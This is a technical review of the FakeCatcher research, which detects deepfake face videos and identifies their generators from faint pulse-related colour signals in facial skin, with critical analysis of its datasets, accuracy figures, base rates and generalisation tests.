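# The FakeCatcher papers: detecting deepfake videos from pulse signals in the face

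## What is the pulse signal in a face video, and why might a fake lack it?

FakeCatcher is a method for telling real videos of faces from deepfakes, videos in which a neural network or similar program has replaced or altered a person's face. It relies on photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures the pulse from changes in the light that skin reflects. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face and changes the skin's colour too slightly for people to see, but an ordinary camera records the change. In *FakeCatcher*, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) proposed that real videos carry this signal in an orderly form and that deepfakes do not. The same three researchers later used the signal for source detection, the harder task of identifying the generator (the program or model) that made a fake.

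### Two ways to fake a face

In a face swap, a program puts one person's face on another person's head. The video of the second person, called the driver video, supplies the head movement and expressions. The exact design of the original deepfake program is unpublished, but Ciftci and colleagues give the usual assumption that it uses a pair of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that code. One autoencoder trains on pictures of person A and the other on pictures of person B. The two encoders stay alike, so the code describes features such as pose and expression, while each decoder learns the details of one face. If a frame of B goes through the encoder and then through A's decoder, the result is A's face with B's expression.

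Expression transfer keeps a person's own features but makes them smile or speak as somebody else did. Face2Face, a program from 2016, reconstructs the target's face from a video and warps it to match the expressions in a driver video of the other person. Later systems do this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

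### How a camera records a pulse

Blood changes the colour of skin because it contains haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2020) explain in *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?* that the haemoglobin in moving blood alters how much light the skin reflects from moment to moment. Haemoglobin absorbs light most strongly between 500 and 600 nanometres, according to *Mobile Robotic Platform for Contactless Vital Sign Monitoring*. A camera's green channel records roughly this band, so it picks up slightly less light when there is more blood under the skin.

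Remote PPG measures this change in ordinary video. A program finds the face in each frame, picks out a region of skin and averages the colour of its pixels, because the change is too faint to measure reliably in any single pixel. Doing this for every frame produces three traces over time, one each for red, green and blue. At 30 frames per second, a heart beating 72 times a minute completes one beat every 25 frames and appears in the traces as a small ripple at 1.2 cycles per second.

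Many things besides the pulse change the same traces. Some light reflects off the surface of the skin without entering it. *Integrating Remote Photoplethysmography and Machine Learning on Multimodal Dataset* notes that this reflection, which carries no information about the heart, often dominates the colour variation. A turning head also changes the colour of a cheek by more than the pulse does. Researchers have therefore proposed many formulas for extracting the pulse from the three traces, and the FakeCatcher papers use two of them.

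### Green-channel PPG and chrominance PPG

The first, G-PPG, keeps the green trace and discards the other two. Its main advantage is that it still works on compressed video. Compression saves space by discarding detail that viewers will not notice, such as the pulse. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Framework for Remote Photoplethysmography Pulse Extraction on Compressed Videos*, measured how much compression degrades the pulse signal. They recorded 18 people in 55 uncompressed videos, sitting still or moving from side to side, with a fingertip sensor for reference. They then compressed the videos with four common methods at ten data rates, from 100 to 20,000 kilobits per second.

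Compression shrank the pulse ripple and, at the lowest bitrates, made the traces jump. One common encoder, x264, also added a false ripple at around 7.5 cycles per second. These distortions mostly affected the red and blue channels, while green mainly lost strength. Zhao and colleagues concluded that mixing the three channels would only reintroduce the noise. However, a single channel gives a program less information to use when the person moves.

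The second method, C-PPG, combines the channels so that changes in lighting cancel out. De Haan and Jeanne introduced it in 2013, and Huang and Dung (2016), in *Measurement of heart rate variability using off-the-shelf smart phones*, set out the formula. First, the program divides each channel by its own moving average, which gives normalised values Rₙ, Gₙ and Bₙ that hover around 1. It then forms two mixtures:

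X = 3Rₙ − 2Gₙ

Y = 1.5Rₙ + Gₙ − 1.5Bₙ

A band-pass filter, which keeps only a chosen range of frequencies, turns these into X_f and Y_f. The pulse signal S is then

S = X_f − αY_f, where α = σ(X_f) / σ(Y_f)

and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a signal swings.

To see why this resists changes in lighting, suppose a lamp brightens by 1%. All three normalised channels rise by 0.01, so X rises by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, and Y rises by 0.015 + 0.01 − 0.015 = 0.01. If flickering light dominates the recording, X and Y change by the same amount, α is close to 1, and the subtraction removes the flicker. The pulse moves green much more than red, which pushes X and Y in opposite directions, so the subtraction strengthens it. With α = 1, the formula reduces to 1.5R − 3G + 1.5B (using the filtered channels). These weights sum to zero, and green's is the largest in size.

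Ciftci and colleagues extract both signals from the left cheek, the right cheek and the middle of the face, but they filter them less than is usual in medical practice. To measure heart rate, Zhao and colleagues, for instance, keep only 0.8 to 5 cycles per second. The FakeCatcher filter keeps 0.7 to 14, and its upper end would correspond to 840 beats a minute. Ciftci and colleagues skipped some of the usual cleaning on purpose, because they found that part of what counts as noise when measuring heart rate helps to separate real videos from fakes. The "pulse signal" in these papers is therefore a colour trace produced by a pulse-measuring formula, and it contains much besides the heartbeat, if there is one.

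### The hypothesis

Because one heart supplies blood to the whole face, pulse signals from different parts of a real face should agree with each other, which Ciftci and colleagues call spatial coherence. The pattern of each signal should also stay stable over time, which they call temporal consistency. They hypothesize that pulse signals are "neither spatially nor temporally preserved in fake content".

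The claim is only that the signals agree *better* in real videos than in fake ones. It could be true even if nobody could read a correct heart rate from either, and even if fakes had some pulse. Demir went further in *Best way to detect 'deepfake' videos?*, a Binghamton University news story about the project, saying of deepfakes that "there is no pulse information." A deepfake that kept a faint, patchy copy of the pulse from its driver video would refute Demir's remark but not the paper's hypothesis. A deepfake with a clean pulse across the whole face would refute both. Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) have since challenged the idea that deepfakes lack a pulse, in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*

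A generator may lose the pulse signal because it learns to make pictures that look right, and a signal that no viewer can see probably counts for very little in that training. In the autoencoder design, the signal would also have to survive compression into a short code. Ciftci and colleagues compare the signal to a mark on a banknote. They argue that physics and biology leave this mark in every real video, and that forgers cannot copy it because they do not know how it is made.

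Generators may not always fail in this way. The researchers sketch a "BioGAN", a generator with an extra component that would penalise it for getting the pulse signals wrong. They say the obstacle is that training it would need a differentiable version of the signal extraction, one that lets the program calculate how a small change in the picture would change the score. They concede that such a generator would limit how long their detector stays useful. The 2020 paper likewise limits its claim to the generators that existed at the time.

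### How this differs from looking for a generator's mistakes

Many detectors of the period were networks trained on the output of one deepfake program, so they learned to recognise that program's errors. In the survey by Ciftci and colleagues, MesoNet, a compact network from 2018, scores 95% on one collection of fakes, but all of those fakes came from Face2Face. Other entries in the survey work only on still images or only for particular people. Another group of detectors looked for behaviour that seems unnatural, such as a lack of blinking or a mouth that does not match the speech.

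FakeCatcher is closer to that second group, though it measures a continuous signal rather than a visible habit. This approach is attractive because a generator's makers can fix its errors in the next version, but a description of real faces stays true whatever the generators do. FakeCatcher is therefore presented as independent of the generator. That is a reasonable hope, but the design cannot guarantee it, because FakeCatcher still learns to tell real from fake using labelled examples of each. Only tests on unfamiliar generators can show how well it works on them.

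### The papers and their authors

Ciftci, Demir and Yin posted the first version of *FakeCatcher* on the preprint server arXiv in January 2019. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* accepted *FakeCatcher* in July 2020. Ciftci and colleagues then presented the source-detection paper at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), held from 28 September to 1 October 2020. An extended version, with further tests on compression, skin tone and gender, appeared in the journal *The Visual Computer* in 2024. In *How Do Deepfakes Move?*, Demir and Çiftçi (2024) used motion instead of colour, and tried to identify generators by magnifying tiny movements of the face.

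Ciftci began the work as a doctoral student at Binghamton University in New York State, under Yin, a computer science professor there. Their laboratory already recorded volunteers with 18 cameras and a chest strap that tracks breathing and heart rate. Demir worked at the chipmaker Intel, on a studio that films people with 100 cameras at once to build three-dimensional scenes. Besides catching fakes, Intel's studio hoped to reverse-engineer the findings and give its own renderings the biological signs of a living person, according to Binghamton University.

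### The datasets

The first two papers use the same five collections of video.

| Dataset | Real videos | Fake videos | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV | 49 | 49 | FakeApp (face swap) |
| FaceForensics | 1,004 | 1,004 | Face2Face (expression transfer) |
| FaceForensics++ | 1,000 | 4,000 | Deepfakes and FaceSwap (face swap); Face2Face and NeuralTextures (expression transfer) |
| Celeb-DF | 590 | 5,639 | Deepfakes or an improved variant (face swap) |
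| Deep Fakes Dataset | about 71 | about 71 | Mixed, mostly unknown |

The counts come from Ciftci and colleagues, except for the even split in the last row, which comes from the 2020 paper. That paper also gives 48 pairs for UADFV. "Deepfakes" in the table is the name of one program. The extended journal version adds two collections, DeeperForensics-1.0 and FakeAVCeleb, and the latter includes fake sound as well as fake pictures.

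FaceForensics++ is the most useful of these for comparing generators, because its makers ran each of 1,000 real YouTube videos through all four programs. Each scene therefore exists in one real and four fake versions. Celeb-DF consists of videos of 59 celebrities, with more than nine fakes for every real video. A detector that labeled every video fake would be right on 90.5% of the full collection, so overall accuracy on Celeb-DF means little without separate figures for real and fake videos.

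Ciftci and colleagues built the Deep Fakes Dataset themselves because the other collections were made with a few known programs under fairly uniform conditions. They gathered 142 videos from news articles, forums, apps and research presentations, which vary in lighting, resolution, compression, make-up and camera movement. The videos average about 13 seconds and total 32 minutes. The paper lists the dataset's size as 30 gigabytes, while the dataset page lists it as 17. The test set is small. Holding back 40% of the videos for testing leaves fewer than 60, so a single video can change the measured accuracy by almost two percentage points.

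When a fake came without its source, Ciftci and colleagues searched for the original. For a fake made from a film, they found the film and cut out the matching passage. When the search failed, they used a similar real video instead to keep the two classes equal. For example, they paired a fake award speech with a real one of similar length, size and setting. They regard this as an advantage, because a classifier then cannot rely on links between a fake and its original. But some of the "pairs" in this dataset therefore show different recordings, and any difference in their pulse signals may come from the lighting or the camera as easily as from a generator.

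## How does FakeCatcher decide whether a video is real, and how often was it right?

Ciftci and colleagues developed FakeCatcher in three stages. They began with an easier task, identifying the fake in a matched pair of videos, and used what they learned to design a classifier for single videos. They then replaced that classifier with a small neural network, which produced the main accuracies they reported. At every stage, the program splits a video into segments of a fixed number of consecutive frames (ω) and examines each segment separately.

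### Picking the fake out of a pair

In pairwise separation, the program receives a real video and its fake counterpart without labels and must tell which is which. Ciftci and colleagues tested this on the 150 pairs in the test portion of FaceForensics, where every fake came from Face2Face. They used six signals per face, G-PPG and C-PPG from each of the three regions.

FakeCatcher first compared simple statistics, such as a signal's mean and spread, and chose a cut-off from a histogram. This was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring how much the signal changed from one frame to the next raised accuracy to 75.69%.

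Accuracy rose much higher with the power spectrum, which shows how a signal's strength is spread over frequencies. A cross power spectrum does the same for two signals jointly, and is large at frequencies where both are strong and keep in step. Ciftci and colleagues calculated it between the C-PPG signals of the three regions, on a logarithmic scale, and took the average. Comparing these averages identified the fake 99.39% of the time with 300-frame segments, or 10 seconds of video, and 95.75% of the time with 64-frame segments. On the Deep Fakes Dataset, where some pairs show different recordings, the same method scored about 84%.

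The 99.39% measures how often the program identified the fake in a pair of videos containing exactly one fake, not how often it classified a single video correctly. With a pair, the program only has to check which of two numbers is larger. The two videos also share their lighting, camera and head movement, so most of these disturbances cancel out. Someone checking a clip from the internet has only one number, and would hardly need a detector if they had the original. When Ciftci and colleagues gave the same cross-spectrum measurements to a classifier that processed one video at a time, its accuracy was only 68.93%.

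The pairwise result may also depend less on agreement between parts of the face than it seems to. Ciftci and colleagues tried rescaling the signals before comparing them, and every method lowered accuracy, to 87.34% at best and 34.03% at worst, which is worse than guessing. Most kinds of rescaling remove differences in overall strength but keep a signal's rhythm, so the drop suggests that the program was partly using the strength of the signals in each video.

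### A classifier for single videos

For the second stage, Ciftci and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM takes a list of numbers, called features, for each example and learns a boundary between two classes. They ran about 70 experiments with different features and settled on a set of 126. Some measure how much the signals from different regions differ, and others measure how regularly a signal repeats or how unpredictable it is. The SVM correctly classified 75% of 300-frame segments from FaceForensics.

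A video usually contains several segments, so the program has to combine their results. Ciftci and colleagues first used voting across segments, then switched to averaging the probabilities that the classifier assigned to them. They report that accuracy rose from 75% of segments to 78.18% of videos with voting and 82.55% with averaging, but their detailed results show that the features and segment length changed too. With 126 features on 300-frame segments, accuracy was 75.16% per video, almost the same as per segment. The 82.55% came from 108 features on 128-frame segments, where the SVM classified 77.50% of segments correctly. Combining segments therefore accounts for about five of the roughly 7.5 points gained.

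Shorter segments gave better accuracy per video, although longer ones had worked better for pairs. On the Deep Fakes Dataset, accuracy per video was 80.35% with 180-frame segments and 66.07% with 300-frame segments. Longer segments are more likely to include a turn of the head or a change of light, and each video has fewer of them to average.

### PPG maps

The SVM's most common error was classifying a real segment as fake, typically because the camera or the person moved or the light was uneven. Ciftci and colleagues reasoned that such disturbances tend to affect only part of a face, so taking signals from many small patches would make the disturbances easier to discount. Using that many patches would have given the SVM too many features to handle, so the researchers turned the signals into pictures and trained a convolutional neural network, which is designed for images.

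To make a PPG map, the program takes the middle region of the face and uses a mesh of triangles to stretch it onto a rectangle, so that each bit of skin keeps its place as the head turns. It divides the rectangle into 32 equal patches, extracts a C-PPG signal from each and rescales the values to run from 0 to 255, like the brightness of a pixel. Each patch becomes one row of the map and each frame one column. In a real face the rows should resemble each other. The spectral version adds another 32 rows, which hold the power spectra of the same patches. (The later source-detection work uses a similar picture, the PPG cell.)

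The network is small, with three convolutional layers that detect local patterns in the map and two further layers that combine these patterns into a number between 0 and 1. This number serves as the probability that the segment is fake.

A 10-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, which make two full segments of 128 frames with 44 left over. Each segment lasts 4.3 seconds, long enough for about five heartbeats at 72 beats a minute. The program turns each segment into an image 128 pixels wide and 64 high. If the network gives the first segment a 0.85 probability of being fake and the second 0.40, a vote would end in a tie, but the program averages the two probabilities to get 0.625 and labels the video fake.

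The network classified 90.66% of FaceForensics videos correctly with plain maps and 96% with the power spectra added. On the Deep Fakes Dataset, adding the spectra raised accuracy from 82.69% to 91.07%.

Ciftci and colleagues also trained the same network on ordinary video frames from the Deep Fakes Dataset. It got 46.89% right, and 54.56% when they cropped the frames to the face, compared with 87.62% of segments when it used PPG maps. This is good evidence that PPG maps make the problem much easier for a small network with fewer than 90 training videos. Ciftci and colleagues take it as proof that the biological signals matter, but the comparison cannot show which part of the maps the network relies on, since the colour traces contain much besides a pulse.

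### Accuracy on real and fake videos

Ciftci and colleagues also report how often FakeCatcher passed real videos and how often it caught fakes:

| Dataset | Generator | Overall accuracy | Real videos passed | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV | FakeApp | 97.36% | 94.93% | 100% |
| FaceForensics | Face2Face | 96% | 94.24% | 97.75% |
| FaceForensics++ | Face2Face | 96.37% | 96.00% | 96.75% |
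| FaceForensics++ | FaceSwap | 95.75% | 94.75% | 96.75% |
| FaceForensics++ | Deepfakes | 94.87% | 93.25% | 96.50% |
| FaceForensics++ | NeuralTextures | 89.12% | 86.75% | 91.50% |
| FaceForensics++ | All four | 94.65% | 88.25% | 96.25% |
| Celeb-DF | Deepfakes or improved variant | 91.50% | 76.40% | 99.41% |
| Deep Fakes Dataset | Mixed | 91.07% | 85.26% | 96.89% |

In every row, FakeCatcher correctly identifies fakes more often than real videos. The gap is widest on Celeb-DF, where it labels almost a quarter of the real videos as fake. The rates there are consistent with correct results on 136 of 178 real videos and 338 of 340 fakes. Those totals match the official Celeb-DF test set described by Wang, Liao and colleagues (2022) in *Deepfake Detection*. Ciftci and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Celeb-DF having far more fakes than real videos, and partly to head movement and lighting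 that disturb the PPG signal.

The overall figure for FaceForensics++ looks better than the class rates because the dataset has four fakes for every real video:

0.2 × 88.25% + 0.8 × 96.25% = 94.65%

With equal weights, the average would be 92.25%. A program that called every video fake would score 80% on this mix without detecting anything. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark for fake-image detectors, warns of the same problem in its own collection, which is 79% fake.

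### When fakes are rare

Outside a test set, most videos are real, and this changes what a flag means. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the standard formula. If π is the share of videos that are fake, T the share of fakes that the detector catches and F the share of real videos that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged videos that really are fake is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If FakeCatcher checked 1,000 videos, 10 of them fake, and performed as it did on FaceForensics++, it would catch nine or ten of the fakes. It would also flag about 116 of the 990 real videos (11.75%), so only about one flagged video in 13 would be fake. At the Celeb-DF rates, it would flag about 234 real videos.

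Ciftci and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed fakes because people usually check the videos that an automatic monitoring system flags. A false alarm takes some of the checkers' time, while a missed fake goes out unchecked. The researchers accept that too many false alarms would overwhelm the checkers, but still consider FakeCatcher a good candidate for real use. That seems fair for a newsroom looking into a few suspicious clips, where fakes are probably common. But a platform that screened a million videos a day, 1% of them fake, would have to clear more than 100,000 wrongly flagged real videos daily.

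Few detectors avoid this problem. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) describe a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of impersonation attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, it would raise about eleven false alarms for every attack it stops. They want anyone who advertises a "99% accurate" detector to state the generators and conditions used in testing, the decision threshold and the assumed share of fakes.

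### Unfamiliar generators and blurred video

To test the claim that FakeCatcher is independent of the generator, Ciftci and colleagues first trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. The table gives the accuracy per video, with dashes for combinations that they did not report:

| Trained on | Tested on FaceForensics | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | Deep Fakes Dataset | UADFV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
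| FaceForensics | – | – | – | 67.61% | – |
| FaceForensics++ | – | – | 86.48% | 84.51% | 97.92% |
| Celeb-DF | – | 83.10% | – | 82.39% | – |
| Deep Fakes Dataset | 86.34% | 80.60% | 85.13% | – | – |

The lowest accuracy, 67.61%, came from training on FaceForensics, whose fakes come from one generator, and testing on the Deep Fakes Dataset. Training on FaceForensics++, which uses four generators, raised this to 84.51%. Ciftci and colleagues conclude that FakeCatcher learns more from a small, varied dataset than from a large, uniform one. That is sensible advice, but a method truly independent of the generator would not need to train on varied fakes.

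The two results on FaceForensics++ are hard to interpret without separate rates for real and fake videos. If Ciftci and colleagues kept the dataset's usual mix of four fake videos to every real one, 80.60% is barely above the 80% that a program would get by labeling every video fake. The 86.34% on FaceForensics is more convincing, because that dataset has equal numbers of real and fake videos.

A second test better isolates the effect of the generator. Ciftci and colleagues trained FakeCatcher on 600 of the 1,000 real videos in FaceForensics++ and on fakes from three of the four programs, then tested it on the other 400 real videos and 400 fakes from the fourth program. Accuracy was 95.25% on Face2Face, 96.25% on FaceSwap and 93.75% on Deepfakes, all within about a point of the figures in the class-rate table. On NeuralTextures it was 81.25%, compared with 89.12% in the table. Ciftci and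 colleagues attribute the drop to NeuralTextures being "an inherently different generative model".

These are respectable results, and three of the four support the claim. However, the fourth matters most for future fakes, because new generators are also likely to differ in kind from old ones. Celeb-DF cannot settle whether the detector generalises to them. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), which expands that dataset to 22 deepfake methods, describes the original as insufficient for judging generalisation because it contains only one face-swap method.

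Ciftci and colleagues also blurred the Celeb-DF videos. They used a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a median filter, which replaces it with the middle value among them:

| Size of blur (pixels) | Gaussian blur | Median filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.50% | 91.50% |
| 3 × 3 | 91.31% | 88.41% |
| 5 × 5 | 88.61% | 83.01% |
| 7 × 7 | 85.13% | 71.42% |
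| 9 × 9 | 70.84% | 65.44% |
| 11 × 11 | 65.44% | 65.25% |

Ciftci and colleagues describe accuracy as relatively unaffected by filters up to 7 × 7. This is roughly true of the Gaussian blur, but the median filter of that size lowered accuracy by 20 points. A program that called everything fake would score 65.6% on the 178 real videos and 340 fakes, so the strongest blurs seem to leave FakeCatcher unable to tell real from fake. The researchers respond that such heavy blurring spoils the picture so badly that nobody would care whether it was authentic. That may be true of a film clip, but people do judge blurry footage when it is the only record of an event.

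### How firm are the figures?

The 91.07% accuracy on the Deep Fakes Dataset matters most for real use, but it comes from a test set of only about 56 videos. It corresponds to 51 correct out of 56, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 96%. The count of 51 is inferred from the percentage, but the dataset's video accuracies for other segment lengths also fit a test set of 56. With 180-frame segments, for instance, the network's accuracy was 85.71%, or 48 of 56. Choosing 128 frames over 180 based on a difference of three test videos probably inflates the reported accuracy slightly.

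Ciftci and colleagues compared FakeCatcher with several other networks on this dataset, and the best of them scored 82.22%, 8.85 points lower than FakeCatcher. They state that all the networks used the same split of training and test videos, but most of the rival scores fit a test set of 45 videos and cannot come from 56. For example, 82.22% is 37 out of 45. This does not establish a fault, since some of the programs may have been unable to process certain videos, but it does mean that the networks may not all have been tested on the same videos. Even if they were, a gap of this size could be due to chance with so few test videos.

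The 96% on FaceForensics, which Intel later quoted in promoting the detector, comes from a larger test set, but Ciftci and colleagues describe that set in two ways. When they introduce the network, they say they trained it on the dataset's official training videos and tested it on the official test set of 150 pairs. When they report the class rates, they give a 60/40 split for every dataset except Celeb-DF, which would mean about 400 test pairs. The 90.66% for plain maps fits the smaller set (272 of 300 videos), while the class rates behind the 96% fit the larger one. Part of the improvement from adding power spectra could therefore come from a change of test videos. In both descriptions, all the fakes used for training and testing came from Face2Face, so the 96% measures how well FakeCatcher recognises one program's output after training on output from the same program.

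## Can the same signals show which program made a fake?

FakeCatcher relies on pulse signals being less orderly in fakes than in real faces, but it does not distinguish between kinds of disorder. In *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?*, Ciftci and colleagues studied these differences. Each generator leaves a residual, a faint pattern of errors, in the videos it makes. Colour errors that change from frame to frame pass through the pulse formula just as a real pulse does, so the signal extracted from a fake should carry a trace of the residual. If this trace differs between generators, a classifier can learn to identify which generator made a fake.

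Jia, Li and Lyu (2022) point out in *Model Attribution of Face-swap Deepfake Videos* that tracing a fake to a publicly available tool can narrow an investigator's search to people who downloaded it. But source detection has to learn the errors of particular programs, whereas FakeCatcher was meant to work regardless of which program made the fake.

### From a face to a PPG cell

The program builds a PPG cell much as FakeCatcher builds its spectral PPG map. It aligns the face, cuts it into 32 squares and turns their C-PPG signals and power spectra into the rows of an image.

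For this task, Ciftci and colleagues used a different classifier, VGG19, a standard image-recognition network with 19 layers. For each segment, it assigns a probability to each of five possible answers: "real" or one of the four generators in FaceForensics++.

To combine the segments of a video, the program converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), averages them for each answer and picks the highest average. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5 and fall steeply as the probability approaches zero. The following invented example shows the effect for a video with three segments, leaving out the three less likely answers:

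| | Face2Face: probability | Log-odds | NeuralTextures: probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Segment 2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Segment 3 | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.40 | −1.26 | 0.38 | −0.50 |

Face2Face would win a vote by two segments to one and has the higher average probability. NeuralTextures wins on log-odds, because the probability of Face2Face in the third segment is close to zero. Using log-odds helps when the network's high confidence is justified, but one confident mistake can outweigh several correct segments.

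### Results on FaceForensics++

Ciftci and colleagues trained the network on 700 real videos and the fakes made from them, then tested it on the other 300 real videos and their fakes. Since every scene has one real and four fake versions, the network could not identify a generator by the people or settings in its videos. It identified the correct source for 93.39% of videos, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 81.9% for NeuralTextures, on which FakeCatcher had also performed worst, to 97.3% for real videos. If the five classes were equal in size, accuracy for the other three generators averaged about 96%.

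The abstract also gives 97.29% as the method's accuracy at detecting fake videos. This matches the share of *real* videos that the network labelled real, so it appears to describe how rarely the method raises a false alarm, rather than the share of fakes it catches. VentureBeat's *AI researchers use heartbeat detection to identify deepfake videos* repeated the claim, reporting that the method "detected deepfakes with 97.3% accuracy". Labelling 97.29% of real videos correctly is still a clear improvement on FakeCatcher, which managed 88.25% on the same dataset, though with a different split between training and testing.

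### How much do the pulse signals add?

VGG19 scored 76.67% on this task without PPG cells, and adding them raised its accuracy by almost 17 points. Xception, the best of the other standard networks in the comparison, scored 83.50% without PPG cells.

Ciftci and colleagues also ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. Accuracy was 92.11% without the power spectra and 88.77% without the pulse signals. Including the pulse signals added 4.62 points, a worthwhile gain that removed about two-fifths of the errors made without them. But accuracy was already almost 89% without them, so most of the advantage over plain VGG19 seems to come from elsewhere in the pipeline. The spectra are calculated from the same signals, though, so a network that keeps the spectra still has some of the information in the colour traces.

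Later work also makes the gap between PPG cells and ordinary networks look smaller. *FAME* (Ahmad, Peng and Chang, 2025) identified the four FaceForensics++ generators from ten ordinary frames per video, shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels. Its network picks out informative parts of each frame and follows them through the sequence. It scored 97.50%, compared with 92.32% for Xception in the same comparison.

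The later study had no "real" class, so its figures are not directly comparable with 93.39%. However, Ciftci and colleagues' results imply an average of about 92.4% on the four fake classes alone, again assuming classes of equal size. Xception achieved almost exactly the same accuracy in the later study, though the pulse method had the slightly harder task of choosing among five answers. Pulse signals can identify these generators, but the evidence does not show that they are necessary or better than ordinary images.

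### Generators that resemble each other

The four programs in FaceForensics++ work quite differently. Face2Face and FaceSwap fit three-dimensional models to the face, Deepfakes uses autoencoders, and NeuralTextures combines a three-dimensional model with a learned texture. So their residuals probably differ more than those of two versions of the same program would.

Jia and colleagues built a harder test from five closely related autoencoders: the original face-swap model and four others that each differed from it mainly in one respect, such as the decoder or the size of the input image. All five used the same real videos, producing 6,450 fakes at three levels of compression. On high-quality videos, their own network identified the right model 71.94% of the time. Xception was right 20.93% of the time, about the same as guessing.

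Compression made the task harder still. Jia and colleagues' network, when trained on losslessly encoded videos, scored 73.64% on lossless videos but 23.57% on low-quality ones. Training on low-quality videos as well raised the second score to 51.63%. Ahmad and colleagues later reached 79.69% on the lossless videos and 47.53% on the low-quality ones.

Jia and colleagues did not test PPG cells, so it is unknown whether pulse signals would separate such similar generators. Their results show that a method's high score on FaceForensics++ is little evidence that it can tell apart two versions of the same software. An investigator with a video from social media would often have to deal with both similar programs and heavy compression.

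### What happens with a new generator?

Ciftci and colleagues extended the method by adding Celeb-DF as a sixth class and retraining the network, which then correctly identified 92.17% of the videos in that class. This suggests that the method can learn to recognise a new generator from examples. It is weaker evidence than the main test, though, because Celeb-DF also differs from the other classes in its people, recordings and processing. The network may partly have learned to recognise the dataset rather than the generator.

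In the second test, the network tended to label fakes as real when they came from generators it hadn't been trained on. Demir and Çiftçi describe a similar tendency in their later motion-based detector. They say the network learns the residuals of the generators it has seen, and "real" becomes the "chaotic" class, where unknown or less confident predictions end up.

A "real" verdict from such a detector means only that it found none of the residuals it was trained to recognise, so a fake from a new program may pass as authentic. The failure also casts doubt on whether the network recognises real videos by an orderly pulse signal. If it did, it should reject an unfamiliar fake that lacked one. Nothing in training requires the network to learn to check for a pulse, because it can do well by recognising the four known residuals.

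One remedy is to let the classifier return "unknown". *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) notes that some methods for still images already do this to avoid confidently naming the wrong source. But recognising that a generator is unfamiliar is harder than naming a familiar one. In *Face-trace* (2026), Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini built a system for synthetic face images that rejects an image when a score derived from the classifier suggests that no known generator made it. The system named known generators with 96.73% accuracy. When it also had to reject unknown ones, its balanced accuracy was 71.25%, where guessing gives 50%.

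Infantino and colleagues then grouped the rejected images by similarity, and 87.74% of them fell into a group dominated by images from their own generator. An investigator could therefore notice that several fakes share a source before identifying it. A pulse-based detector could in principle group unfamiliar fakes the same way, but it would first have to stop classifying them as real.

The extended version in *The Visual Computer* reports the same two main accuracies and covers six datasets. Its abstract gives no separate figures for the added tests on compression, skin tone and gender. Another test adds noise to the facial landmarks, the points the program uses to align the face. Errors in these points would make the 32 squares slide across the skin, mixing movement into every signal.

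### Magnifying motion instead of colour

Demir and Çiftçi worked on the same task using movements too small to notice. They reasoned that exaggerating the motion in a real video should show facial muscles moving together, while exaggerating it in a fake should mostly magnify the generator's errors.

Their program takes four samples of 16 frames from different parts of a video, aligns the faces and magnifies the motion in two ways. The first uses a trained network to separate shape from texture in each frame, exaggerate the changes in shape and rebuild the picture with the motion doubled. The second breaks each frame into wave-like patterns of different sizes and directions. Tiny movements shift these patterns slightly, and the program amplifies the shifts over five frames at a time. A network whose filters span both time and space then classifies the combined result, and the program averages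 the probabilities from the four samples.

Combining the trained network with the wave patterns gave 95.92% accuracy on individual samples, compared with 91.54% for the network alone and 85.61% for the wave patterns alone. Increasing the magnification of motion to tenfold lowered the trained network's accuracy to 74.90%.

On FaceForensics++, now with a fifth generator called FaceShifter, the method named the correct source for 97.77% of videos. The first version of the paper, which used majority voting and reached 97.17%, breaks the results down as follows:

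| Actual source | Correctly identified | Labelled real | Labelled as another generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face2Face | 99.33% | 0.67% | 0% |
| FaceShifter | 99.67% | 0.33% | 0% |
| FaceSwap | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| NeuralTextures | 93.00% | 5.67% | 1.33% |
| Real | 91.00% | – | 9.00% |

Nearly all the misidentified fakes were labelled real. That first version used "fake detection accuracy" for the 91% accuracy on real videos. The published version corrects this and includes a warning not to confuse the two measures. According to the table, the method labelled about 98.7% of the fakes as some kind of fake and wrongly flagged 9% of the real videos.

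Demir and Çiftçi report that their motion method is 4.08 points more accurate than the pulse method. They give the pulse method's accuracy as 93.69%, compared with 93.39% in the original paper, and their test includes FaceShifter, which the original did not. Over the five classes that both tests share, the motion method's figures in the table average 96.7%, a lead of about three points. The motion method was much better at identifying NeuralTextures (93.0% against 81.9%) but worse at recognizing real videos (91.0% against 97.3%), so the pulse method would raise fewer false alarms when screening footage that is mostly real.

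How the samples were combined affected accuracy more than expected. Averaging their log-odds, as in the pulse paper, gave 90.61% accuracy, lower than for single samples. Demir and Çiftçi suggest that log-odds may suit longer videos. With only four samples, one confident mistake can shift the average a lot.

To test whether the method generalises, they applied the trained model to the Deep Fakes Dataset, whose generators are mostly unknown, and reported that it recognised 92.64% of the real videos. This is encouraging about false alarms under varied conditions, but it does not measure how many fakes from unfamiliar generators the model caught. That figure matters more, because the model tends to classify such fakes as real.

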